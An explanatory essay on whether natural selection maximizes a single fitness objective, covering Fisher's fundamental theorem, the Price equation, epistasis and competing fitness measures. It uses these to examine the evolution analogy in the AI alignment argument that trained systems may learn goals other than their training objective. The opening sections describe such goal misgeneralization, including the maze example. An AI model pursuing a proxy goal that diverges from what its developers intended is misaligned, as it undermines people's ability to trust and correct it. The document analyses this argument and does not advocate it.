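# Whether natural selection optimizes a single objective

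## What a single objective for evolution would mean

In natural selection, inherited differences that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists use "fitness" to mean success in leaving descendants or copies of genes, and ecology textbooks often describe selection as maximizing it. Population geneticists, who study selection through the mathematics of gene frequencies, have long doubted that it does anything so simple. Their doubts also matter to a debate about artificial intelligence, in which a well-known argument treats evolution as an optimizer with one goal.

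According to one argument, evolution selected the ancestors of humans for fitness, but humans do not pursue fitness. They use contraception, and some decide to have no children. A process that shapes minds by selecting for one thing can therefore produce minds that want something else. In the same way, an AI system trained to score well on some measure may end up pursuing something other than that measure, and the difference may show only when the system meets conditions unlike those of its training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument in technical terms. The argument's claim about human motives is fairly easy to accept. Presumably few people would agree to the trade described in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which they would die at once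 and have their atoms rebuilt into something that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can.

The claim about evolution assumes that selection shaped humans for one thing. Hubinger and colleagues identify it, "to a first approximation", as inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness. They add in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and described fitness as "a very exact, very simple loss function". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refers to a "single, unified objective"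 in the main text but concedes in a footnote that natural selection is not particularly simple or unified. The people who make the argument therefore know that they are simplifying, but whether the simplification is harmless depends on what it leaves out.

### Genes, alleles and the causes of evolution

A gene is the basic unit of inheritance, a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring. Most genes code for a protein. The genome is an organism's entire set of DNA. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*. Nearly all of the human genome is on 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. The rest is in the mitochondria, structures within the cell that children inherit only from their mother.

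A place in the genome is a locus, and the alternative versions of the DNA at that place are alleles. Because chromosomes come in pairs, a person carries two alleles at most loci. Someone with two copies of the same allele is a homozygote, and someone with two different alleles is a heterozygote. A hundred people carry two hundred copies of a gene, and if twenty of those are the same allele, that allele has a frequency of 10 per cent. Population geneticists usually use "evolution" to mean change in these frequencies.

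Selection changes allele frequencies whenever the carriers of an allele leave more offspring, on average, than other members of the population. In a simplified case that ignores the pairing of genes, carriers of allele A leave 1.1 offspring each and everyone else leaves 1. If A starts at 10 per cent, the population average is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.01, and A's share of the next generation is 0.11 / 1.01, or about 10.9 per cent. In general, an allele's new frequency equals its old frequency times the fitness of its carriers, divided by mean fitness, the average over the whole population. This rule contains no goal. It compares the carriers' current fitness with the current average, which changes as the population changes.

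Selection is only one of the processes that change allele frequencies. Mutation, a change in the DNA sequence, supplies new alleles whether or not they are useful. Genetic drift changes allele frequencies at random. For example, a few carriers of a useful allele may die in a flood, and in a small population a harmful allele can become more common by chance until every member has it. Migration brings in alleles from other populations. An objective "for evolution" could therefore be at most an objective for selection, and the other processes would still change populations regardless of it.

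### Loss functions and outer objectives

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, programmers choose a loss function, a rule that takes the network's outputs on some examples and returns a single number, where lower is better. For a language model that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is high when the model gives the actual next word a low probability.

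Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters. For each of them the training program computes the gradient, meaning how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, and moves the parameter a small step the other way:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

Suppose a network has one parameter, x, and a loss of (x − 3)². At x = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves x to 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a real model repeats this step many times, on billions of parameters at once.

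The loss function is an outer objective, the criterion by which an outer process, such as training or selection, keeps or changes what it shapes. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base objective. What the process shapes may have an objective of its own, which can differ from the outer one. In their toy example, a program learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so a program that heads for doors and one that heads for red things receive identical rewards. Distinguishing them would require a maze with blue doors and red clutter.

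In that example, a programmer wrote down the outer objective before training started, but nobody wrote one down for natural selection. Saying that selection has an objective means that some function could play the role of the loss function, and this means little unless we restrict which functions count. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap "optimizes" something if we allow a function that gives 1 for behaving exactly as the cap does and 0 for anything else. A similar worry arises in biology over the maximand, the quantity that a process or an agent maximizes or behaves as if it maximized. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015), the philosopher Birch noted that many functions formally qualify as maximands for organisms, since a function only has to assign a number to every possible phenotype (an organism's observable traits). The interesting question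 is whether any of these functions is both biologically meaningful and at or near its maximum in real organisms when evolution reaches equilibrium.

### Four meanings of "fitness is maximized"

Biologists do not agree on a single measure of fitness, and the several they use can conflict. Even if they agreed on one, it would still be unclear what it means for that measure to be at a maximum. Birch distinguishes four claims, two about the mean fitness of a population and two about the fitness of individual organisms. In each pair, one claim describes equilibrium, when allele frequencies have stopped changing, and the other describes the direction of change before that.

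- MAX-A (mean fitness, equilibrium): a population rests at a stable equilibrium "if and only if its mean fitness is maximized".
- MAX-B (mean fitness, change): away from equilibrium, selection "will reliably drive it in the direction of greater mean fitness", even if something else keeps the population from the maximum.
- MAX-C (individual fitness, equilibrium): the equilibrium is stable "if and only if all organisms adopt the phenotype that maximizes their individual fitness", out of those that are feasible.
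- MAX-D (individual fitness, change): away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population "in the direction of a point at which" every organism has that best feasible phenotype, even if it never gets there.

In a later article, *Fitness maximization*, Birch argues that none of these four similar-sounding claims entails any other. A population's mean fitness might rise steadily but stop short of its maximum, which would satisfy MAX-B and violate MAX-A. Or every maximum might be an equilibrium that selection seldom reaches.

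In the textbook case of sickle-cell anaemia, mean fitness can be at its maximum while most individuals lack the fittest phenotype. People with two copies of the sickle allele have the disease, people with one copy resist malaria, and people with none lack that resistance. Suppose these three groups have illustrative fitnesses of 0.1, 1 and 0.9. With random mating, the sickle allele settles at a frequency of 10 per cent, at which 81 per cent of people have no copy, 18 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. Mean fitness is then 0.91, and it would be lower at any other allele frequency, so under MAX-A this is a stable equilibrium. Under MAX-C it is not, because 82 per cent of the population lack the best available phenotype. A population made up wholly of one-copy carriers could not stay that way, because a quarter of their children would have two copies and a quarter would have none, and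 mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.75 in one generation.

Birch suggests that the two principles can be reconciled if they describe different timescales. MAX-A would cover the short-term reshuffling of existing alleles, and MAX-C would cover a much longer period in which mutation might produce new alleles, such as one that protects against malaria without causing anaemia. This removes the contradiction but doesn't show that either principle is true. All four principles are contested. Population geneticists have built models in which selection alone lowers mean fitness, and others in which a population settles at a point that isn't a maximum of any kind.

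The argument about AI probably doesn't need the two of the four claims that concern equilibrium. People say a network was trained for low loss because training kept pushing the loss down, and few suppose that training reaches the lowest possible loss. The biological counterparts of this claim about training are MAX-B and MAX-D, and describing humans as optimized for their own inclusive fitness fits MAX-D best.

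Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, distinguishes fitness as a predictor of changes in gene frequency from fitness as a standard for judging whether a change in phenotype is an improvement. A loss function fills both roles, because its slope determines the next adjustment and its value grades the result. It is an open question whether one quantity can fill both roles in biology. Even if a measure correctly predicted which allele will spread next, it would not necessarily accumulate over time.

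### Trade-offs, rival parties and missing rankings

People who deny that evolution has a single objective may mean quite different things, and some of these claims don't weaken the argument about AI.

A single objective can involve trade-offs. Suppose a haulage firm is choosing a cruising speed for its lorries. Driving faster saves wages but burns more fuel. Over 100 kilometres, wages come to £40 at 60 km/h, £30 at 80 and £24 at 100, while fuel comes to £22, £28 and £40. The totals are £62, £58 and £64, so the firm should choose 80. It has one objective because wages and fuel are both costs in pounds and can be added together. Ecologists routinely think of organisms in this way. Birch quotes a 1992 textbook by Roff that assumes both that selection maximizes some measure of fitness and that trade-offs limit which combinations of traits are possible. For example, a bird that lays more eggs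 has less food for each chick, and selection favours the number of eggs that leaves the most surviving young. By the same reasoning, conflicting urges in humans are not evidence that selection had more than one objective, since a single criterion can produce many motives.

Suppose instead that several parties each have their own score to maximize. At a seated concert, one person stands to see better, the people behind must then stand to see at all, and soon everyone is standing. Everyone scores 3 if all sit and 2 if all stand, while a lone stander scores 4 and a lone sitter in a standing crowd scores 0. Each person does better by standing whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if all had stayed seated. Each concert-goer has an objective, but the crowd has none, or at least none that its behaviour serves. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which each party does the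 best it can given what the others are doing. Birch observes that when a population reaches a Nash equilibrium, its mean fitness is rarely at its maximum and is sometimes at its minimum.

For the haulage firm, a pound of wages offset a pound of fuel before anyone chose a speed, but at the concert nothing fixes how much one person's view is worth relative to another's. An observer could invent weights afterwards that make the standing crowd optimal, just as one could invent an objective for the bottle cap. In some games, however, every move that benefits the party making it also raises one common quantity, so many parties do behave like a single optimizer. Whether a biological conflict has this structure has to be checked case by case. Where it does not, the question of what selection optimized humans for has no answer until someone specifies which party's objective is meant.

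Sometimes no single score can rank the options. In the playground game, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If the higher score always won, rock would have to score more than scissors and scissors more than paper. Rock would then score more than paper, but paper beats rock. In a large population of players who copy whoever is currently winning, paper does best and spreads when most play rock. Once paper is common, scissors spreads, and then rock again. Each strategy has a definite rate of success at every moment, so fitness in the predictor's sense exists throughout and correctly forecasts the next change. But selection only ever favors whatever beats the currently common strategy, and there is no fixed scale on which the population rises. Birch uses such cycles against MAX-D, because each type outcompetes its immediate rivals and yet the replacements add up to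 no progress toward any optimum.

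## Whether selection raises average fitness: Fisher, Wright and Price, 1930 to 1972

Biologists long believed that Ronald Fisher had proved MAX-B, the claim that selection reliably pushes a population towards greater mean fitness. Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, presented his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). It states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness at that moment. Variance measures how much the members of a population differ. It is the average squared distance from the mean, so it cannot be negative, and the theorem therefore seemed to rule out any fall in fitness. Fisher compared the theorem with the second law of thermodynamics, by which the disorder of a closed system never decreases, and claimed for it "the supreme position among the biological sciences".

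Two years later the American geneticist Sewall Wright offered a picture that seemed to fit. In his adaptive landscape, each point stands for a possible set of allele frequencies, and its height is the mean fitness of a population with those frequencies. Selection carries a population up the nearest hill, but that hill may be a low one, and selection alone cannot take the population down and across the valley. Wright thought that in a species split into many small, partly isolated populations, chance, in the form of genetic drift, would sometimes move one of them to the foot of a higher hill, and selection would then carry it up.

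Many readers combined Fisher's theorem with Wright's adaptive landscape, and Wright encouraged them. In Wright's equations, an allele's frequency changes in proportion to the slope of the landscape, and he repeatedly cited Fisher's theorem as the rule for how populations climb it. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) notes that Wright still used the theorem this way in 1988, in what was probably his last publication. Teachers passed the combination on to students, as in East Tennessee State University's course notes *Adaptive Topographies* (2003), which take the theorem to mean that populations are "pulled uphill" by selection.

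In 1941 Fisher objected that Wright's equation treated selection as if the average condition of the species governed it, when selection acts on individuals. In 1958 he denied ever having written about mean fitness in Wright's sense, and added that a quantity that never decreases exists only in the special cases Wright had chosen. These objections had little effect, perhaps because the two men argued mainly about drift and whether major adaptive change needs it. Wright also wrote more about the theorem than Fisher did, and Frank argues that biologists largely took their view of it from Wright.

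### The Price equation and the simple form of the theorem

The Price equation, a later and more general result, makes it easier to see what the hill-climbing reading assumes. George Price of the Galton Laboratory in London presented it in a short note (Price 1970) as an equation for changes in gene frequency, but it turned out to hold for any measurable trait. The derivation below follows Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

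Sort the parents into types, numbered i. Let qᵢ be the fraction of parents who belong to type i, wᵢ their fitness (here, the average number of offspring each leaves) and zᵢ their value for some trait, such as height. Let q′ᵢ be the fraction of offspring that come from parents of type i, whatever the offspring themselves are like, and let z′ᵢ be the average trait value of those offspring. A bar marks an average over the whole population. Types with above-average fitness increase their share:

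q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

The change in the average trait is the offspring's average minus the parents' average, where Σ means adding up over all types:

Δz̄ = Σq′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Now subtract and add Σq′ᵢzᵢ, the average that the offspring would have if they all matched their parents. Regrouping gives

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σq′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

The sum with q′ᵢ − qᵢ is the effect of selection, since it is zero unless some types leave more offspring than others. The sum with z′ᵢ − zᵢ is the effect of imperfect transmission, since it is zero if offspring match their parents. Substituting the rule for q′ᵢ turns the selection sum into Σqᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)zᵢ / w̄. Statisticians know the part above the line as the covariance of w and z, which is positive when fitter types tend to have higher trait values. In its usual form the Price equation therefore reads

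Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

where E is an average over the parents and Δz is the difference between a parent's offspring and the parent.

The trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and if offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the transmission term disappears. What remains is the simple form of Fisher's theorem:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Suppose a population contains two clonal types in equal numbers, one leaving 3 offspring each and the other 4. Mean fitness is 3.5, and the variance is 0.25, because every individual is 0.5 from the mean. In the next generation the types make up 3/7 and 4/7 of the population, so the new mean is 3 × 3/7 + 4 × 4/7 = 25/7, or about 3.571. The rise is 1/14, which is exactly 0.25 divided by 3.5. The mean goes on rising towards 4, more and more slowly, as the fitter clone takes over and the variance runs out.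 (Fisher treated time as continuous and fitness as a growth rate, so the original theorem has no division by the mean.)

Critics have called the Price equation empty. One group compared it with the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that the secret of success is to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank, who was apparently the first to describe the equation as a mathematical tautology, replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same thing in a more useful form. Biologists can apply the equation to groups and to the individuals within them at the same time, and researchers have extended it to ecology, epidemiology and learning algorithms. But an identity that holds for any two populations linked by descent cannot show that any quantity increases. In the example of the clones, fitness was guaranteed to rise only because we also assumed that offspring have their parents'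 fitness. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, ranks the Price equation above Fisher's theorem for a related reason, which is that the theorem follows from the equation only after one narrows the trait to the heritable part of fitness and sets the transmission term aside.

Even among clones, selection does not follow the steepest path to higher mean fitness. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, plotted a case with three clonal types of fitness 3, 2 and 1, in which mean fitness always rose but not in the direction of its fastest increase. A clone grows in proportion to its numbers, so the fittest clone adds few individuals while it is rare, however much they would raise mean fitness. Selection among clones does follow the steepest path if distance is measured so that a given change in frequency counts as larger for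 a rare type than for a common one. Under that measure, it is a form of gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed.

### Recombination and interacting genes

The assumption that offspring have their parents' fitness fails in sexual populations, where each child gets a new mixture of genes. According to Birch, mean fitness still rises to a maximum if fitness depends on one locus, mating is random, genotypes differ only in their chances of survival, and their fitnesses do not change with frequency. Even then, "variance" needs a narrower definition.

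In the sickle-cell example, mean fitness at equilibrium is 0.91 and the variance in fitness is 0.0081, so the simple formula predicts that mean fitness will rise to about 0.919. It stays at 0.91 because the fittest people are those with one copy of the sickle-cell allele, and they cannot reliably pass on the state of having one copy. Fisher's "genetic variance" leaves out differences of this kind. The calculation gives each allele a fixed value, its average effect, chosen so that adding up the values of a person's alleles predicts that person's fitness as closely as possible. The variance of these predictions is the additive genetic variance. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, bearers of either allele have an average fitness of 0.91, so the two alleles have the same average effect. The additive variance and the change in mean fitness are therefore both zero.

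Even with this repair, the claim that mean fitness rises can fail when there are two loci. An example is a population of organisms that carry one copy of each gene and mate at random, with each offspring equally likely to inherit either parent's version of each gene. One gene has alleles A and a, and the other has B and b. AB has a fitness of 1.2, ab has 0.8, and Ab and aB each have 0.5. The effect of each gene depends on the other, which geneticists call epistasis.

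If half the population is AB and half is ab, mean fitness is 1 and AB parents supply 60 per cent of the genes in the next generation. Of the offspring, 36 per cent have two AB parents, 16 per cent have two ab parents, and 48 per cent have one of each. Half of that last group are mismatched, so the new population is 48 per cent AB, 28 per cent ab and 24 per cent mismatched, with a mean fitness of 0.92. Alleles A and B have each risen from 50 to 60 per cent because their carriers left more offspring, without mutation, drift or migration, but mean fitness has dropped by 8 per cent. It recovers in later generations as AB takes over, but the initial drop violates MAX-B.

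The standard citation for results of this kind is a 1964 paper by the statistician Patrick Moran, on two loci with two alleles each. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) credits Moran with proving, among other things, that mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next and that it is not a function of allele frequencies alone. In the example above, a population with 25 per cent of each combination has the same allele frequencies as the starting population, but its mean fitness is 0.75 instead of 1. A landscape that plots mean fitness against allele frequencies therefore has no single height at that point.

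Moran's remaining result is that a population can come to rest at a point that is not a maximum, a minimum or any other stationary point of mean fitness. In a less general example, a population settles at a lower mean fitness than it started with. Suppose that individuals have two copies of each of two genes, and that fitness is 1 for those with different alleles at both genes, 0.6 for those with matching alleles at both, and 0.4 for those with matching alleles at only one. If every egg and sperm is either AB or ab, in equal numbers, half the population has a fitness of 1 and half 0.6, for a mean of 0.8. Without recombination the population would stay there. If the genes are on different chromosomes, however, individuals with different alleles at both genes also produce Ab and aB eggs and sperm. Mean fitness drops to about 0.63 in the next generation and settles at 0.6. This lower state is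 stable, since the population returns to it after a small disturbance, so the example violates MAX-A as well.

Warren Ewens in 1968 and Samuel Karlin in 1975 added similar results, and Birch concludes that both MAX-A and MAX-B are extremely dubious when several loci affect fitness. Competition can lower mean fitness even without these genetic complications. *Population Genetics and Sociobiology* (2002), a history of the dispute, treats work from the 1960s as proof that Fisher's theorem does not hold when fitness depends on more than one locus.

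### The partial change

One could attribute the fall in mean fitness in these examples to recombination rather than selection, and Fisher seems to have had something similar in mind. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that commentators had misread the theorem for forty years because they took it to describe the total change in mean fitness. Fisher meant only the part due to natural selection, which he defined very narrowly as the direct effect of new allele frequencies when every allele keeps its old average effect. He counted everything else as a change in the environment, including not only the weather, crowding and other species, but also dominance (the interaction between two alleles at the same locus) and epistasis.

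The split is easiest to see as a question of which standard one uses to judge the new population:

total change = (new population by the old standard − old population by the old standard) + (new population by the new standard − new population by the old standard)

Fisher's theorem concerns only the difference in the left-hand brackets. In *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Ewens and Lessard (2015) state that this "partial change" equals the parents' additive genetic variance divided by their mean fitness in a model with separate generations.

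The theorem holds exactly in the example of AB and ab. In the starting population, AB individuals are fitter than ab individuals by 0.4. No mismatched individuals exist yet, so there is no way to tell how much of this advantage is due to each gene. Dividing it equally gives A and B an advantage of 0.2 each and predicts a fitness of 1.0 for the mismatched types. By this old standard, the new population has a mean fitness of 0.48 × 1.2 + 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 1.0 = 1.04, a rise of 0.04. (An unequal division would give the same mean.) The rise equals the additive variance, 0.04, divided by the original mean, 1, as the theorem requires. But the mismatched offspring actually have a fitness of 0.5, so the actual mean is 0.92. Under Fisher's scheme, selection raises mean fitness by 0.04 and the environment lowers it by 0.12, although nothing outside the organisms has changed.

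Price had good evidence that Fisher meant this. Just before stating the theorem, Fisher referred to the increase in fitness "due to all changes in gene ratio", and in 1941 Fisher wrote that a change in the proportions of genes is itself a change in the environment. Fisher also pointed out that a species' average growth rate has to stay close to zero, or the species would die out or overrun the earth, so Fisher could hardly have thought that mean fitness keeps rising. Birch adds that Fisher had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. Price blamed the confusion mostly on Fisher's writing and listed pages of misprints and missing explanations. The 1958 edition of Fisher's book seems to contain two versions of part of the derivation, one after the other. Price supposed that Fisher had not made clear to the publisher that most of the old version should be deleted.

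Population geneticists paid little attention to Price's reading until Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, explained it and extended the proof to many loci. A later paper, *The fundamental theorem of natural selection in Ewens' sense*, supplied a term missing from one of the equations and confirmed that the theorem holds for many loci even when mating is not random. The theorem still requires a large population, so that chance averages out, and fair inheritance, meaning that neither allele of a pair is more likely to get into eggs or sperm.

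### What the exact theorem is worth

Biologists thought better of the theorem once they understood it. A. W. F. Edwards, one of the few who suspected before Price that Fisher might be right, still considers hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for evolution, so defending the theorem does not commit anyone to Wright's picture. Alan Grafen values its generality. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (LaGatta, 2022) quotes his observation that Darwin did not make separate arguments for traits affected by one gene, by two and by many, and his request for a mathematical version that is equally general. James Crow liked the theorem but not its title. In *Here's to Fisher, Additive Genetic Variance, and the Fundamental Theorem* (2002), he writes that Fisher's statement is not exact and therefore not a theorem, though it says a great deal about evolution in a few words.

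Steven Frank gives the fullest defence of Fisher's theorem. Selection acts under the conditions of the moment, so Frank sees no way to isolate its effect except by holding those conditions fixed and measuring against them. Physicists do something similar when they study one force apart from everything else that moves a body. *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations* (Frank 2015) compares the theorem with d'Alembert's principle in mechanics. In an accelerating car, the seat pushes the passenger forward, but the passenger stays still relative to the car because the car is accelerating too. Similarly, selection improves organisms relative to current conditions, but those conditions keep changing, often because competitors are improving as well.

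In this comparison, Frank defines fitness as a type's growth relative to the rest of the population. The average of that quantity can never change, because the frequencies of all types always add up to one. The gain from selection and the loss from the changing frame therefore cancel exactly. For example, if the fitnesses of the clones, 3 and 4, are each divided by the current mean, the average is 1 in every generation. This definition may be a good way to study a force, but average fitness defined this way is a poor candidate for what evolution maximizes, because it cannot rise.

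Birch considers whether the partial change could still support MAX-B. If the partial change were the change that selection causes, selection would always act to raise mean fitness, even when other causes lowered it by more. Frank and Grafen appear to accept that it is. Birch, like Ewens, rejects this because selection itself alters the average effects that the theorem holds constant. While the sickle allele is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy, and their fitness is 1, against 0.9 for most other people. As selection makes the allele more common, more people inherit two copies, and at a frequency of 10 per cent the allele's advantage is gone. Malaria is no less common than before, and no genotype's fitness has changed. Selection has removed the advantage by spreading the allele, but Fisher's scheme attributes the loss to the environment.

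The philosopher Samir Okasha has proposed a more careful description, in which the partial change is what selection would achieve in a constant environment. The environment must then include the rest of the genome, which is reasonable from the position of a single allele, since the other genes in the body are part of its surroundings. Birch replies that selection cannot act in a constant environment of this kind when genes interact or when fitness depends on frequency, because selection changes how common the genotypes are. The revised principle would hold only where those complications are absent, and biologists already knew that MAX-B holds there. This reply is hard to answer, and it does not depend on any flaw in the theorem.

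Ewens has suggested a more modest use for the partial change, as the part of the total change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. If the AB and ab population had reproduced by cloning, for example, the next generation would have been 60 per cent AB and 40 per cent ab, with a mean fitness of 1.04. With random mating the mean was 0.92, but the partial change is 0.04 in both cases.

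Although Price had rescued the theorem, he thought it less important than Fisher did. At every instant selection improves a species for the conditions of the instant before, but the standard of fitness then changes, so the improvements need not add up on a fixed scale. Price thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise. A neural network's loss function, by contrast, normally stays the same from one training step to the next, so programmers can say that training has made progress. Price wanted biology to have a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard, and he ended the paper with a challenge to find "a deeper definition of this elusive concept 'fitness'".

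## Rival definitions of fitness, from the 1950s

Biologists already had several definitions of fitness when Price asked for a deeper one. In the examples so far, fitness has mostly meant the number of offspring an organism leaves, which works well if every member of a population breeds at the same age and conditions never change. Since the 1950s, biologists studying species that breed at various ages, or live in conditions that vary from year to year, have paid more attention to other measures. Which of two types is fitter can depend on the measure, so the claim that evolution optimized humans for "fitness" may be ambiguous.

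### Counting offspring

Realized fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually has. Biologists can count it in the field, but it depends heavily on luck. Expected fitness is the average number the organism would have if it could live its life many times over in identical circumstances. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) gives the example of an organism with a 50 per cent chance of no offspring, a 25 per cent chance of one, and a 12.5 per cent chance each of two and three. Its expected fitness is 0.875. Expected fitness combines survival with fertility. If an egg has a probability p of reaching adulthood, and an adult leaves e offspring on average, the egg's expected fitness is p × e. A trait that makes organisms robust but sterile therefore has a fitness of zero.

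The fitness of a single organism matters little in evolutionary theory. Sober remarks that people study the evolution of tuna fins but not of a single tuna. The fitness of a trait is the average fitness of the individuals that have it. A slow gazelle with sharp eyes may leave more young than a fast one with poor eyes, even if fast gazelles do better on average. The fitness of an allele is an average over all its copies, and it can change while the fitness of every genotype stays the same, as happens when the sickle allele spreads.

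Frank favours defining the fitness of any type, such as an allele or a genotype, by its role in the Price equation. Fitness defined this way is always correct about the past, because it is calculated from the outcome.

### Breeding early or breeding more

Lifetime reproduction, written R₀, is the number of offspring that a newborn can expect to leave over its whole life. (In species with two sexes, biologists usually count only females and their daughters.) It depends on two schedules, which *The geometry of reaction norms yields insights on classical fitness functions* calls the building blocks of life-history theory: the probability lₓ of surviving from birth to age x, and the average number of offspring mₓ at that age. Multiplying them at each age and adding up gives

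R₀ = Σ lₓmₓ

The growth rate r also takes account of when the offspring arrive. A lineage with growth rate r multiplies by eʳ every year in constant conditions, and r is the solution of the Euler–Lotka equation:

Σ e^(−rx) lₓmₓ = 1

The factor e^(−rx) discounts later offspring in the way that an interest rate discounts later payments.

Suppose that type A leaves two offspring at age 1 and dies, while type B leaves three at age 2 and dies. The offspring are clones, and all survive to breed. B has the higher lifetime reproduction, 3 against 2. But A has the higher annual growth rate, r. For A, 2e^(−r) = 1 gives r = ln 2, or 0.69, while for B, 3e^(−2r) = 1 gives r = (ln 3)/2, or 0.55. After ten years, a newborn A has 1,024 living descendants and a newborn B has 243.

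A's advantage depends on the population growing. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains that an offspring born early into a growing population makes up a larger share of it than one born later, when the population is bigger. But no population grows forever, and once its size stabilizes, the average r is 0 and the average R₀ is 1, whichever type has taken over. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, complained that this had confused biologists, who described R₀ as both maximized and necessarily equal to 1.

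Whether A or B wins depends on how crowding kills. Suppose it kills the same fraction of every age group each year. A population of A grows until half survive each year, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. A lone B in that population must survive two years to breed, so it leaves 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 offspring on average, and its line dies out. A population of B settles when about 58 per cent survive each year, and a lone A there leaves about 1.15 offspring and spreads. A wins whether it starts out common or rare, as expected from the growth rates.

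Now suppose that crowding kills only newborns. A population of A stops growing when half its newborns survive, and a single B in that population then leaves 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 surviving offspring. A population of B stops growing when a third of its newborns survive, and a single A then leaves 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67. B therefore replaces A, as expected from its higher lifetime reproduction. Kokko credits a 1995 paper by Mylius and Diekmann with showing that biologists cannot choose between r and R₀ until they specify what limits the population, and that in some cases neither measure works.

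Winners also need not grow faster or become more numerous. In one laboratory experiment, *Escherichia coli* have evolved for more than 70,000 generations. Kokko notes that the evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two compete in one flask, but yield fewer cells than the ancestors when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger.

Reproductive value is used to compare individuals rather than types. *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* (2014) defines it as the expected number of descendants after a given number of generations. In the settled population of B where two-thirds of newborns die, a newborn leaves one offspring on average and a one-year-old leaves three. The one-year-old therefore has three times the reproductive value, even though the two are genetically identical.

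Distant descendants are hard to count in the wild, so field biologists often rely on lifespan or the number of offspring in a single year. *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?* examines how well such short-term measures predict reproductive value. Its introduction states that natural selection maximizes fitness, but acknowledges that biologists have not agreed on a mathematical definition of fitness for all populations.

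### Good years and bad years

Averages over time raise a different problem. Suppose a variable type alternates between 1 offspring per head in one generation and 3 in the next, while a steady type always leaves 1.9. The variable type has the higher arithmetic mean, 2 against 1.9. But growth compounds across generations, so over two generations the variable type grows by a factor of 1 × 3 = 3 and the steady type by 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. After ten generations, a founder of the variable type has 243 descendants and a founder of the steady type has about 613. If the variable type leaves 3 offspring per head in the first generation instead of 1, it is ahead after one, three and five generations and behind after all others.

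The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, predicts this result. For the variable type it is √3, or about 1.73. It is roughly the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean, here 2 − 1/4 = 1.75, so greater variance lowers it when the arithmetic mean stays the same.

Biologists often trace geometric mean fitness to a 1955 paper by the geneticist Dempster, or to work in the 1960s. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, found the idea in advice that Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, gave a merchant more than two centuries earlier. The merchant has goods on a ship that will be worth 10,000 roubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink, and insurance costs 800 roubles, well above the average loss of 500. To maximize the geometric mean of his wealth, the merchant should still insure if he has less than about 5,043 roubles besides the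 cargo, because losing it would then take most of his wealth. A lineage that nearly dies out in a bad year is in a similar position.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, warns that the geometric mean "misleads as often as it helps" as a guiding principle. One reason is that types compete for limited room. In Dempster's model, all members of a type do well or badly together. If average success is close to 1, a type is expected to increase in frequency in the next generation when its mean success, minus its frequency times its variance in success, exceeds the same quantity for its rival.

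Suppose one type has a mean fitness of 1.02 with a variance of 0.1, and its rival has a constant fitness of 1. The variable type is expected to increase in frequency while it makes up less than 20 per cent of the population, although its geometric mean fitness is only about 0.97. When it is common, its good years mainly increase competition among its own members. Over many generations the steady type will still usually win, so the best forecast for the next generation differs from the best long-term forecast.

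Stearns notes that if bad years are rare, a risky type can outcompete a cautious one for hundreds or even thousands of generations. Population size also matters in a model of reef fish competing for a limited number of sites, which Autzen and Okasha (2022) describe in *On geometric mean fitness*. In small populations, the probability that a rare allele eventually takes over predicts success better than the geometric mean does, but in large ones the geometric mean predicts it correctly.

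### The charge of tautology

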